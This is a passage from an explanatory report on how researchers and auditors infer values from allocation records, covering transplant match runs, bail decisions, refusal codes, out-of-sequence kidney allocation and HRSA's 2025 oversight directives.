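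Chan and colleagues assume that the aim is always the best outcome for the patient, so in their model every change in the weights counts as a change in belief. They argue that in medicine, violating this assumption would imply malicious intent. That seems too strong, since a centre might refuse a liver because its surgeons are busy or because it wants to protect its published survival rate. They accept that their account is only one plausible explanation of the behaviour, and Hüyük and colleagues likewise don't claim to have found anyone's real intentions.

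### Newer models of clinical decisions

A patient's history can also make a steady practice look changeable. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network to turn each patient's history into a new set of simple weights for the next decision. The method was tested on antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive-care patients, using seven measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. Its AUC was 0.82, against 0.57 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.84 for the best opaque network. The gain was smaller, from 0.66 to 0.72, for predicting which patients doctors would send for an MRI scan in a study of Alzheimer's disease.

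After the first decision, the antibiotic weights fell into two groups that almost perfectly matched whether the patient had received antibiotics at the previous step. Doctors tended to continue what they had started. If more patients began to arrive already on antibiotics, a model without that history could show a change in prescribing policy when only the patients had changed. This is one reason *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* recommends including every factor that affects both the treatment and its outcome.

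Other researchers want to learn from a decision-maker whose practice is changing, but describing the change is not their main goal. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *IBCB*, simplified the calculation for decision-makers who update their policy in batches. They report that their method runs much faster than several existing ones and can learn from novices. *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* proposes discarding the early decisions and copying the later ones. This suits someone who wants to imitate an experienced clinician, but an auditor checking whether a new guideline changed anything needs the early decisions for comparison.

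*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds a readable model of how doctors usually treat a condition such as sepsis, and proposes the most common treatments as the recommended policy. Because many past patients received those treatments, the records give more reliable estimates of how well the policy would work than they do for the unusual treatments that a reinforcement-learning system may suggest. But the most common treatments depend on which years the records cover. If doctors changed their practice halfway through, the recommended policy could be the one they had abandoned.

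## When does a pattern in the record show a value?

Decisions 5 and 9 in the hospital's log still need explaining. Both times the organ went to the less sick patient, who lived much closer. The staff may prefer local people, but at least three other explanations also fit all ten decisions.

| Explanation | How it fits the log | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff prefer nearby patients | They treat 20 miles as worth one point of urgency | They still favour nearby patients when distance makes no medical difference |
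| Transport has a limit | Nobody more than 150 miles away can arrive in time | Even a huge lead in urgency doesn't help a patient beyond the limit |
| Nearby patients benefit more | Every 20 miles of delay cancels the benefit staff expect from one point of urgency | Distance matters less once the hospital can preserve organs for longer |
| The sicker patient refused | The hospital offered the organ to the sicker patient both times | Phone records or case notes show the offers |

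The preference and benefit explanations use the same formula, so they predict the same choice for any pair of patients. A longer log listing only urgency and distance would not show which is right. A transport limit predicts different choices in cases the log lacks. If a patient 200 miles away were 15 points sicker than one 10 miles away, staff who treated one point of urgency as worth 20 miles would choose the distant patient, but staff with a 150-mile limit could not.

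If refusals were unrelated to distance, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that the only two refusals fell on the two sicker patients who lived farthest away. That is unlikely, but someone who searches a log for patterns will often find an unlikely one by chance. Patients who live far away may also refuse more often because they don't want to travel.

Only the first explanation implies that the staff think nearby people should come first. The others are compatible with the staff caring equally about everyone.

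### What the decision-maker knew

Doctors and caseworkers can see things about people that researchers can't find in the records. If a surgeon refuses to operate because a patient looks too frail, and the record doesn't mention frailty, researchers using a model may attribute the refusal to the patient's age.

Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2025), in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, tested whether choices about kidneys contain useful information of this kind. They studied 175,640 US patients who joined the kidney waiting list between 2000 and 2010, and followed their survival until February 2020. They measured benefit as life-years from transplantation, the difference between a patient's median survival with and without a transplant.

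Patients who accepted a kidney may differ in health from those who refused one, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Agarwal and colleagues instead used two sources of variation that should be unrelated to a patient's unrecorded health. The first is chance differences in which kidneys become available to patients with the same priority. The second is local scarcity. A hospital can be choosier where kidneys are plentiful, but the local supply shouldn't change how long a given patient would live with a given kidney.

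| How the kidneys are assigned | Average life-years gained |
|---|---|
| At random | 7.54 |
| By the existing priority rules, with no right to refuse | 8.05 |
| As actually happened, with refusals | 9.29 |
| To maximize life-years | 14.08 |

Allowing patients to refuse kidneys added 1.24 years to the gain from the priority rules alone. Patients were more likely to accept kidneys that suited them well, partly for reasons missing from the data. Many refusals that look fussy may therefore have been sound predictions.

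The 1.24 years reflect both unrecorded information and hospitals' responses to recorded facts such as the donor's age. The model assumes that hospitals have no unrecorded information about survival that changes over time, so it can't account for a patient developing a fever on the day of the offer. And choices that lengthen lives don't prove that surgeons were trying to maximize life-years. The most effective assignment would have given more kidneys to relatively healthy patients, which many people would reject as unfair to the sickest.

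Researchers who find a departure can't assume that the decision-maker knew something useful that they don't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones.

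### People who never reach the ranking

About 750,000 people in the United States have end-stage kidney disease, according to Agarwal and colleagues, and about 100,000 are waiting for a kidney. Some of the rest are too ill for surgery or already have a transplant, but others might have benefited from one and never joined the list. Match runs can't show how anyone weighed the claims of people who never joined.

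Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with diabetes and 100 without, all equally suitable for a kidney transplant. It lists 20 of the patients with diabetes and 60 of the others, then offers kidneys strictly by waiting time. A model of the rankings would correctly give diabetes a weight of zero, even though patients with diabetes were a third as likely to be listed.

People also drop out between listing and transplant. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 42.9% of the patients who registered had diabetes, compared with 33.4% of those who received a kidney from a deceased donor. Hospitals may have refused more offers for patients with diabetes. But priority depended mainly on waiting time and tissue match, and people who die sooner are less likely to reach the front of any queue. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know who was still alive and eligible at each offer.

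### Outcomes for only some people

To judge whether a decision expressed a value or a prediction, it helps to know what would have happened otherwise, but records usually show outcomes for only one group. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person instead of keeping them in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

This problem arises in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compares bail judges with a machine-learning model. The judges may have detained people who seemed riskier in court than on paper. If so, a model trained on released defendants would underestimate the risk of detained defendants with the same records.

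When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, we can use a lenient judge's cases to estimate what a strict judge's detainees would have done if released. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 70, and 7 miss court. If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 18 and 28 would have missed court, depending on what the 10 she detained would have done. The same range should apply to the strict judge's 100 defendants because the groups are alike. Subtracting the 7 who did miss court leaves between 11 and 21 of the 30 people the strict judge detained, or 37% to 70%. Applying the 10% rate among the people the strict judge released to those 30 would have predicted only 3.

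Rambachan (2022) used limits of this kind in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* to look for judges who mispredict. Suppose a judge releases everyone whose risk of missing court is below some cutoff and detains everyone above it. She may have private information about each defendant, and her cutoff may vary with a characteristic that affects how she values release, such as race. But among defendants of the same race, no group she releases should miss court more often than any group she detains would have if released.

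Suppose that 45% of the defendants a judge released despite several missed hearings went on to miss another, while at most 30% of those she detained with clean records would have missed one if released. No single risk cutoff for detention is consistent with both rates, whatever she noticed in the courtroom. She could have had fewer missed hearings with the same number of people in jail by detaining some of the first group and releasing as many from the second.

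By this test, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. They responded too weakly to the difference between defendants at very low and very high risk.

The test requires researchers to assume limits on how detained defendants might have behaved if released, and to assume which characteristics of defendants can affect a judge's values and which can affect only her predictions. Rambachan shows that without both assumptions, almost any judge's choices could be consistent with accurate beliefs and some set of values. A judge who detains people with missed hearings because she thinks they deserve it would violate the second assumption, and the test could wrongly count her values as a mistake. According to Rambachan, the 2018 comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues needed stronger assumptions because it pooled the judges, and so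 had to assume they shared the same values and had equally good private information.

### Reasons chosen from a menu

Even when a record includes reasons, they depend on the options that the form allows. Until December 2021, a US hospital that refused an organ could give "donor age or quality" as its reason, from a list last revised in 2004. Konigsburg (2021), in *Update to Refusal Codes*, reports complaints that the list was outdated and vague, and that some codes combined several reasons. The OPTN then replaced the list with a more detailed one.

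*Update to Refusal Codes 24-Month Post-Implementation Monitoring Report* (Zehner, 2024) compares the two years before the refusal codes changed with the two years after. "Donor age or quality" accounted for 67.2% of recorded kidney refusals before the change, while "donor age" accounted for 4.7% on the new list. The most common reason after the change was that the kidney had spent, or would spend, too long in cold storage (21.4%), followed by unacceptable test results (15.4%) and the donor's medical history (11.6%).

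The number of refusals counted also rose, from about 4.5 million to 6.4 million, so the kidneys offered may have changed. But the removal of the old catch-all reason from the list of codes is enough to explain most of the shift. A researcher who took the codes literally would conclude that hospitals had suddenly stopped caring about donors' age.

The new codes are more specific, but the reasons they record may still not be the real ones. Sumit Mohan, who led the study of declined kidneys by Husain and colleagues, said in a news release from Columbia University Irving Medical Center that hospitals presumably refused mainly because they expected a better offer soon. Neither "donor age" nor "cold storage" describes that judgment, and the 2021 list has no code for it except "other". Hospitals attributed only 0.07% of kidney refusals to the availability of the transplant team or facility. Staff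 shortages may rarely matter, or busy teams may record a problem with the kidney instead, since they can nearly always find one.

Hospitals can also refuse for several patients at once, and Zehner analyses these entries separately. A reason given for a whole group is weak evidence about how a hospital judged any one patient.

### Entries that earn priority

When a score determines who gets help, staff have an incentive to change what goes into it. Suppose hospital staff score one patient's urgency at 28 and another's at 30, but want the first to have the organ. If they raise the first patient's score to 32, the log will show the hospital following "sickest first" perfectly. A model fitted to that log would give urgency too much weight and leave out whatever made the staff favour that patient.

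The rise in MELD exceptions for liver patients before the 2015 cap may have happened without dishonesty, partly because the formula missed real needs and partly because hospitals learned what to ask for.

Researchers can check whether an entry becomes more common once a rule rewards it, or whether scores cluster just above a cutoff. Neither pattern proves manipulation, because staff may also test patients more carefully when the result matters. Comparing the scores with the laboratory's results would give better evidence, though it can't show why the staff wanted a particular patient to come first.

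### Mistakes that look like preferences

Even with a complete and honest record, researchers would have to decide which choices showed what people wanted and which were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't settle this. They were writing about AI systems that try to learn people's aims by watching them.

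They describe a person by two things, a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each possible action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those aims into choices. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and errors. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, π, so any pair that satisfies

$$p(R) = \pi$$

fits the evidence. For every possible *R*, there is a planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour. Applied to the hospital's log, the staff might

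- want nothing at all and follow a fixed habit;
- want exactly the ten choices they made and choose perfectly;
- want the opposite of those choices and always do the worst thing by their own standards.

All three fit perfectly. More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not pick out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its aims. Reversing the sign of both barely lengthens the program, so a person who pursues an aim competently is about as simple to describe as one who pursues its opposite incompetently. The absurd explanations above need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation must also specify how strongly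 each bias affects each kind of choice, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

We rightly reject the idea that transplant surgeons want their patients to die, but we do so by assuming that surgeons generally want their patients to live and are fairly good at their jobs. Nothing in the log establishes either point. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem with David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not by themselves establish what ought to be.

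The ranking models in earlier sections assume that errors are random, so if people make the same mistake every time, the models count it as a preference.

For example, suppose staff care equally about every year of life. One patient would gain 10 years from a fresh organ but lives 200 miles away, and another would gain 7 and lives next door. The journey would reduce the distant patient's gain to 9 years, but staff believe it would reduce it to 6, so they choose the nearer patient. A researcher who used the true gains would infer that staff value the nearer patient's years at least 1.29 times as much (9 divided by 7), when they had only misjudged the journey. PROGRESA's auditors faced the same difficulty because they did not know what gains officials had expected.

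### What the checks can establish

Random assignment can show that decision-makers differ. If two judges see similar defendants and one releases many more, the difference comes from the judges. They might differ in their values, their beliefs about risk or how they use the evidence, and random assignment alone can't show which.

When a fact is missing, researchers can calculate how much it would have to matter to explain the result. Suppose a larger hospital log includes 200 decisions in which the sicker patient lived over 150 miles farther away, and the less sick patient got the organ in 120 of them. Unrecorded refusals could explain all 120 cases only if 60% of the sicker patients had refused the organ. If the staff's phone records suggest that at most 25% did, refusals explain at most 50 of those cases. At least 70 of the remaining 150 decisions, or 47%, still need another explanation.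 Researchers can vary other assumptions in the same way, and Rambachan recommends reporting how the results change depending on which characteristics are allowed to affect a judge's values.

Predicting decisions that were not used to fit the model is a good test of whether a pattern is stable. But a consistent mistake is as easy to predict as a consistent value. Predicting what happens after conditions change is more informative. If the hospital gets a plane and distance stops affecting decisions, a transport limit becomes a much more plausible explanation than a preference for local people. If distance still affects them, a preference becomes more plausible, although staff may not have updated their beliefs about travel.

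Interviews can show which options people thought they had and what they expected to happen. They are weaker evidence about motives, because people may forget or give the reason that sounds best. The lawyer on the Seattle committee, for instance, doubted that he would follow his own stated principle. Researchers should interview staff soon after the decision, before telling them the model's results, and ask about facts that can be checked, such as whether a helicopter was available.

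### Before calling a weight a value

An inferred weight is reasonable evidence of a value if all of these hold:

- The record covers everyone who could have received the resource, or researchers know how the others dropped out.
- The decision-makers had a real choice, and refusals, transport limits or vacancies don't explain the pattern.
- Researchers have separated the weight from the benefits that the decision-makers expected at the time, including any they misjudged.
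- The entries describe people's actual circumstances, and staff did not adjust them to get a particular result.
- The weight survives plausible assumptions about missing information and outcomes.
- The researchers state what they assume about the decision-makers' aims and competence, and defend it with evidence from outside the choices themselves.

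## How is practice audited against a written protocol?

An auditor can check whether staff followed a written rule without considering what they valued. The hospital departed from "sickest first" in decisions 5 and 9, whatever its reasons. But most real rules are longer than "sickest first", change over time and allow exceptions, so the auditor must first work out what the rule required in each case.

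A careful audit has six steps:

1. Find the rule in force on the date of each decision, including any temporary variances. An auditor who applied the 2018 lung zones to a lung allocated under the later composite score would find departures that never happened.
2. Turn the rule into a program that lists every choice the rule permits.
3. Run the program on what staff knew at the time. If a laboratory corrected a blood test the next day, the program should use the uncorrected result.
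4. Compare the permitted choices with the recorded one.
5. Investigate each mismatch and decide whether it was a permitted exception, an error in the data, the result of limited capacity, unexplained or forbidden.
6. Test whether the departures favour particular groups or institutions.

Writing the program tends to expose gaps in the rule. In a February 2025 directive, HRSA (2025) pointed out that OPTN policy did not define an organ "offer", and that procurement organizations seemed to be making some offers by text message and personal cell phone. A programmer could not tell from the policy whether a text to a surgeon counted as an offer.

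The first three steps are easier in US transplantation because the match run already ranks candidates for each organ according to the rule. An auditor can check whether staff made their offers in that order. But this check assumes the hospitals' entries are accurate, so it can't catch an inflated urgency score.

### Fitness and precision

Computer scientists have a general method for comparing records with rules. In process mining, they use time-stamped logs to study how an organization actually works. One branch of it, conformance checking, replays each logged case against a model of the permitted steps. Two of its measures are useful here, and for single choices they can take a simple form:

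$$\text{fitness} = \frac{\text{recorded choices that the rule permits}}{\text{all recorded choices}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \text{average of } \frac{\text{different permitted choices that staff made}}{\text{different choices that the rule permits}}$$

The second formula averages over the kinds of situation in the log. "Sickest first" has a fitness of 0.8 for the hospital's ten decisions.

A vague rule makes high fitness easy to achieve. Suppose a rule lets staff give an organ to any of the ten highest-ranked candidates, and they always pick the first. Fitness is 1, but precision is 0.1, because staff use one of the ten options the rule allows. They are following a narrower, unwritten rule, which an auditor who reported only "100% compliance" would miss. Measuring precision requires a long log, because in a short one staff may not have had occasion to use every option.

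Conformance checking also covers the sequence of steps. Suppose the procurement organization skips the first candidate, whose hospital would have refused the kidney, and offers it to the second candidate, who accepts. The kidney goes to the same person as it would have under the rule, so an auditor who compared only recipients would miss the departure. Comparing the steps would show that the first offer and its refusal are missing.

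### An audit of 1,000 allocations

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 allocations. Of these, 950 actually went to the person the match run put first among those willing to accept, and the other 50 were departures. Errors affect 2% of the records, and each error makes a correct allocation look like a departure or the reverse. The program then flags 19 of the 950 correct allocations and 49 of the 50 departures, 68 in all. The auditor investigates them and finds the following.

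| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | 19 | A clerk entered the wrong blood type |
| Permitted exception | 12 | The intended recipient developed a fever after the organ arrived, so the hospital used it for another patient |
| Capacity | 9 | A storm closed the airport |
| Unexplained | 18 | Staff chose "other" as the reason and added nothing |
| Forbidden | 10 | Staff sent the organ straight to a hospital they liked working with |

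Before the investigation, fitness appears to be 93.2%. Correcting the errors and counting the permitted exceptions as compliant raises it to 96.3%. The auditor can show that 1% of allocations were forbidden, and the figure would be 2.8% if all the unexplained cases were forbidden too. The capacity cases need a separate judgment, because a closed airport explains why staff departed from the list but excuses the departure only if the rule allows it.

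The same 2% error rate makes the program's flags much less reliable when departures are rare. With 20 true departures in 1,000, the program would flag about 20 real ones and 20 false ones, so half of the flags would be wrong. With 190 true departures, only about 8% of the flags would be wrong.

Errors in the records can also make institutions that depart from the protocol equally often appear to differ. Suppose two procurement organizations each made 500 of the allocations and 25 of the true departures, but one has errors in 1% of its records and the other in 3%. The program would flag about 30 cases at the first and 38 at the second. An auditor should therefore check the quality of each organization's records before comparing their rates.

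The auditor needs to investigate the flagged cases and also a random sample of those that looked correct, because some errors hide departures from the protocol. If 1 in 20 of the 932 allocations that looked correct concealed a departure, the audit would have missed about 47, nearly as many as it found.

### Patients skipped on the match run

Out-of-sequence allocation was once rare. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that it accounted for about 1 in 45 transplanted organs in 2018.

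The New York Times investigated the growing practice of skipping patients on organ transplant waiting lists. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the report as *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored*. Reporters analysed more than 500,000 transplants performed since 2004. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, they identified skipped patients from allocation records and bypass codes, which staff enter to explain why a candidate got no offer. They found that officials had skipped patients for nearly 20% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier.

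Most of the skipping happened through "open offers", in which a procurement organization chooses a hospital and lets it give the organ to any of its patients. Organizations had historically done this in about 2% of cases. By the time of the investigation, almost all of them were skipping patients at least 10% of the time, and a few more than 30%.

The reporters described Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who was first in line for a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below him. Auditors have to state whether they are counting organs or people denied their turn, because this case would be one departure by the first count but could be thousands by the second.

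The reporters also found that more than 1,200 people had died over five years after getting close to the top of a list and being skipped. They added that the patients' doctors might have turned the organs down. Given how often hospitals refuse offers, many probably would have. Each organ also went to somebody else, who might have died without it. The figure therefore counts people who lost a chance at a transplant because of the practice, and doesn't measure how many more people died because of it.

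A 2023 heart allocation in Los Angeles shows how hard the sorting can be. The procurement organization OneLegacy tried to place the heart with the first two patients on the list, then made an open offer to Keck Medical Center of USC, which gave it to the 115th. Damon Gault, who was eighth on the list, died six weeks later. OneLegacy replied that it had less than 12 hours to find a recipient, which is a claim about capacity. An auditor could test that claim by checking how long the earlier offers took and estimating how many more OneLegacy could have made. Keck said that its own higher-ranked patients were not good matches, but this doesn't explain why patients at other hospitals got no offer.

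When officials ignored the list, the organs went disproportionately to white and Asian patients and to college graduates. This could happen without anyone choosing patients by race or education, if the hospitals that receive open offers have more such patients. Researchers could test this by comparing the people who received these organs with the higher-ranked patients at the same hospital, and then comparing the hospitals with one another. More than a dozen hospitals also had "hot lists" of preferred candidates, according to Becker's summary, and those lists would be worth checking first.

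A peer-review committee reviewed out-of-sequence cases and closed more than 99.5% of them without action, often on the grounds that the organ would otherwise have gone to waste. But the Times reported that skipping had become so common that UNOS and the committee couldn't examine each case closely. An auditor would therefore have to class many of the closed cases as unexplained, rather than as permitted exceptions, until somebody had checked whether the organ was at risk.

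### Favoured hospitals

HRSA now reports monthly on each procurement organization, including where its out-of-sequence organs go. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* illustrates these reports with an imaginary organization that made 856 allocations in a year, 156 of them out of sequence. One hospital received 6.4% of the out-of-sequence organs (about 10 of 156) but only 2.7% of all the organs (about 23 of 856).

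If out-of-sequence organs had been distributed like the rest, we would expect that hospital to get about 4. For a hospital picked in advance, chance would produce 10 or more about once in 250 times. But this hospital stands out because it ranked first in the table, and among 100 hospitals like it, at least one would show a gap that large by chance about a third of the time. An auditor should check whether the same hospital ranks first again the next year.

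A hospital may also receive the most out-of-sequence organs because it accepts organs that others refuse. The report therefore lists how readily each nearby hospital accepts offers. If a hospital received many out-of-sequence organs but was no readier than its neighbours to accept ordinary offers, favouritism or business ties would become a more plausible explanation. HRSA's directive mentions such a concern about one organization that often placed organs out of sequence at a local hospital with which its chief executive had business ties.

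### Does skipping save organs?

Procurement organizations say they skip patients to prevent waste. AOPO, their trade association, calls out-of-sequence allocation an emergency protocol for organs that may go unused because hospitals have declined them so often. It reports that procurement organizations recovered 9,275 kidneys in 2024 that hospitals declined and nobody used. In its response to the Times, AOPO blames rules that discourage hospitals from accepting organs from older or sicker donors.

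The argument is reasonable for some organs. A kidney deteriorates while hospitals consider it in turn, so each refusal leaves less time for the next hospital. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that surgeons would rather transplant older kidneys quickly nearby than spend hours collecting refusals from distant hospitals. Skipping 50 people to place an organ that would otherwise be discarded takes nothing from them, provided that none of them would have accepted it.

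The records don't support the claim that staff skip patients only for organs like this. The Times found that 37% of the kidneys allocated out of sequence in 2024 had above-average quality scores. For other organs, donors' ages differed little between normal and out-of-sequence allocations. A good kidney can still be at risk if a flight is cancelled, and *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* warns that kidneys are allocated out of sequence for many reasons. But skipping patients to place an average kidney is much harder to defend after two refusals than after 200. HRSA's compliance reports therefore show how many hospitals had received an offer before the skipping began.

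Federal officials reject the defence. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* argues that organ non-use rose along with skipping, and that procurement organizations that skip more also tend to waste more. An unreleased report by doctors and researchers, which the Times obtained, also found no evidence that ignoring the lists reduced waste.

HRSA's comparisons are weak evidence that skipping patients doesn't help. For example, an organization with 100 hard-to-place kidneys might waste 50 if it followed the list, but 40 if it skipped patients for 60 of them. Another organization with 100 easy-to-place kidneys might skip patients for 5 and waste 10. The first organization skips more and wastes more, even though skipping saved ten kidneys. Something similar may have happened nationally, because organizations were recovering more hard-to-place organs from older donors and from donors whose hearts had stopped.

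Events in 2025 are a little more informative. Skipping became less common, and according to the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, the kidney discard rate fell by 7.2%, its first improvement since at least 2020. If skipping had been saving large numbers of kidneys, we might have expected discards to rise. But donations from deceased donors also fell that year, and the group suggests procurement organizations had become more cautious. If they stopped recovering the most doubtful kidneys, discards would have fallen regardless of any change in skipping.

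A better test would follow similar organs from the moment when a procurement organization has to decide whether to skip patients on the waiting list. The two kidneys of one donor are a natural comparison because they share the donor's age and medical history, and *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* studies such pairs. To measure waste, though, the data must include kidneys that nobody used, and the data behind HRSA's sample report leave out organs that no hospital accepted. At least 154 of the 156 out-of-sequence organs in the sample reached a patient, but this is almost no evidence about whether skipping kept them from being wasted, because any organs that no hospital accepted even after patients were skipped would be missing from the data.

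### The 2025 directive

HRSA's directive described "potentially widespread non-compliance" and disputed the legal basis of the practice. Federal regulations let an organ go to someone other than the next person on the list to avoid wasting it. HRSA said that only a transplant hospital, not a procurement organization, could use this exception, and only after it had received an organ and found that the intended patient could not use it. The hospital also had to show that the particular organ would otherwise be wasted, and a general wish to avoid waste was not enough.

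This interpretation reclassifies many cases. AOPO maintains that the OPTN had permitted the emergency protocol for years, and a committee that closed nearly every case had given staff little reason to think otherwise. HRSA was interpreting an existing regulation, so on its reading the skipping had never been lawful. Someone auditing 2023 should report how many departures were forbidden under each interpretation. The choice between them changes the legal result, but staff who relied on the committee's decisions are less blameworthy than staff who ignored a clear instruction.

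The directive also ordered the OPTN to define an offer, prohibit offers to a hospital for its patients as a group, audit the use of "other, specify" as a reason for skipping, and propose a way to show the public how often patients were skipped. The OPTN then adopted two definitions of allocation out of sequence. The operational definition covers any allocation that deviates from the match run and is inconsistent with policy. The analytical definition covers any allocation in which staff used one or more of five bypass codes. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists the codes, which include an attempt at expedited placement, a donor medical emergency and "other".

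Counting codes is much faster than investigating cases, but the codes can be wrong in both directions. Staff may choose "other" for a legitimate reason, or skip a patient without using any of the five codes. HRSA (2025) recognized in June that enforcement was likely to change practice.

By December, HRSA had found records that the analytical definition could miss. Its letter to the OPTN (HRSA, 2025) described open offers in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate. The procurement organization typically changes the first patient's "yes" to "no" in the computer system. The final record then shows an ordinary refusal followed by an ordinary acceptance, which fits the rule. HRSA also found refusals that were later changed to bypasses or acceptances. The final match-run data keep only the latest answer for each candidate, so auditors need the earlier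 entries too.

### Rules and rates in late 2026

A public federal dashboard showed that 15.2% of allocations were out of sequence in June 2025, down from 19% for 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The OPTN (2026) board heard in April 2026 that early data showed a reduction since 2025, but the meeting summary gives no figure. The decline is probably real, since organizations knew that HRSA was watching them, but its size remains uncertain as long as staff can alter recorded answers.

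Procurement organizations must follow the match run unless the OPTN has approved a variance, and HRSA's compliance guidance lists no approved variance for expedited placement. In January 2026, an OPTN working group proposed defining an offer as one that goes through the network's own computer system, names a particular candidate and carries a time stamp, according to that month's OPTN (2026) board summary. In August the board was still preparing to vote on sending the policy out for public comment, as the OPTN (2026) agenda shows. The American Society of Transplantation (AST, 2026) reported in July that HRSA had also proposed a regulation to strengthen its oversight of the network.

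Procurement organizations are still under pressure to place more organs. In November 2026 Medicare's administrators finalized a rule that keeps the organizations' performance targets and should open 35 service areas to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). An organization can therefore lose its territory for placing too few organs and also face discipline for the shortcut it used to place them.

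### Refusals that break no rule

Hospitals' lawful refusals of organs can affect who gets one as much as skipping patients on the waiting list does. *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Syed Ali Husain, whose study of declined kidneys appeared earlier. He told the Associated Press that one large study had found "about a 16-fold variation" in how quickly patients get a kidney at different hospitals. He attributes this variation partly to surgeons' differing experience with kidneys that have complex anatomy or come from older, sicker donors.

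Some areas have only one transplant hospital near the top of the match run. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* points out that such a hospital can refuse a kidney for its first five patients and accept it for the sixth. If the procurement organization had given the hospital an open offer, the same person might have received the same kidney. The five patients are passed over either way, although the hospital's refusals are lawful and the open offer is a departure from protocol.

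The legal difference still matters. When a hospital refuses an offer for a named patient, it makes a decision about that patient, and the record shows who made it. With an open offer, nobody has to consider the first five patients. But the difference is mostly formal if the hospital refuses named offers without looking at the patients' files.

An audit against the match run gives both careful and careless refusals perfect fitness. To tell them apart, an auditor has to compare hospitals that received similar offers for similar patients. Suppose two hospitals each receive 200 such offers, and one accepts 60 while the other accepts 15. The rule permits both totals, but the second hospital should be able to explain the difference. It might lack surgeons at weekends, or its doctors might believe their patients do better by waiting. Patients' survival after a refusal would help show whether the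 doctors are right. The 16-fold figure can't distinguish careful from careless refusals by itself, because the local supply of kidneys and the patients on each list may also differ between hospitals.

### Checking a rule against its own principles

Staff can follow a protocol perfectly even if it leaves out something its authors said they cared about. To find such omissions, an auditor can take each professed principle, invent pairs of cases that differ only in what that principle concerns, and run them through the protocol's formula. If the two cases in every pair get the same result, the principle has no direct role in the formula.

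The economist Tayfun Sönmez has described a mismatch of this kind in guidance for rationing ventilators during a pandemic. The guidance endorsed instrumental value, the idea that people who can help save others, such as intensive-care nurses, should receive some priority, but the formula gave it no role. Under a formula based only on the chance of survival, a nurse and a retired clerk with equal chances would tie. If the clerk's chance were slightly better, the clerk would come first, however many patients the nurse might have gone on to treat. A hospital that followed this formula in every case would have a fitness of 1, and a doctor's decision to put the nurse first would count as a departure in the audit.

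Sönmez and his colleagues trace the difficulty partly to the use of a single ranked list. Ranking essential workers first might give them every ventilator in a severe shortage, which planners found unacceptable, while using their status only to break ties would rarely affect who got one. The economists instead proposed reserving a share of the ventilators. With ten ventilators, a hospital could set aside two for essential workers and allocate the other eight by chance of survival alone. This formula would at least carry out the guidance's stated aims, though people can still reject instrumental value as a principle.

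The same check is useful for organ allocation. In feedback on the OPTN's plans, HRSA (2025) defined fairness as allocating organs according to the match sequence. By that definition, an audit of offers could never show that the sequence itself was unfair. HRSA paired the definition with a transparency principle that the OPTN should describe and correct the unintended consequences of its policies.

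The rules for kidneys that many hospitals have refused may need correction. Federal regulations require the OPTN to avoid wasting organs, yet a procurement organization has no approved way to speed up the search for a recipient. The OPTN's working group has drafted criteria for an expedited kidney pathway. The board has also discussed letting several hospitals consider such a kidney at once, though it would still go to the highest-ranked patient for whom it was accepted. If the OPTN adopts an expedited pathway, auditors will have to determine how much of any later fall in the out-of-sequence rate comes from staff skipping fewer patients and how much comes from the new rule permitting some of what staff already did.

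## What do people say should count when they are asked?

People outside an institution may disagree with its written rules even when its practice follows them exactly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, report that most kidney exchanges use medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time. Many people in their surveys also wanted transplant centres to consider a patient's dependants, any record of violent crime, and misbehaviour that had caused the kidney disease. This disagreement would not appear in the rules or in the records of hospitals that follow them.

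An elicited judgment is a person's answer to a hypothetical case that a researcher poses in a survey or interview, as in the survey of Mexican residents about cash transfers. The main advantage is that the researcher chooses the cases. The hospital's log had no patient who was both 200 miles away and 15 points sicker than a rival, but a survey can describe one. It can also state how many years each patient would gain, so respondents don't have to guess. None of the patients it describes has refused the organ or failed to reach the waiting list.

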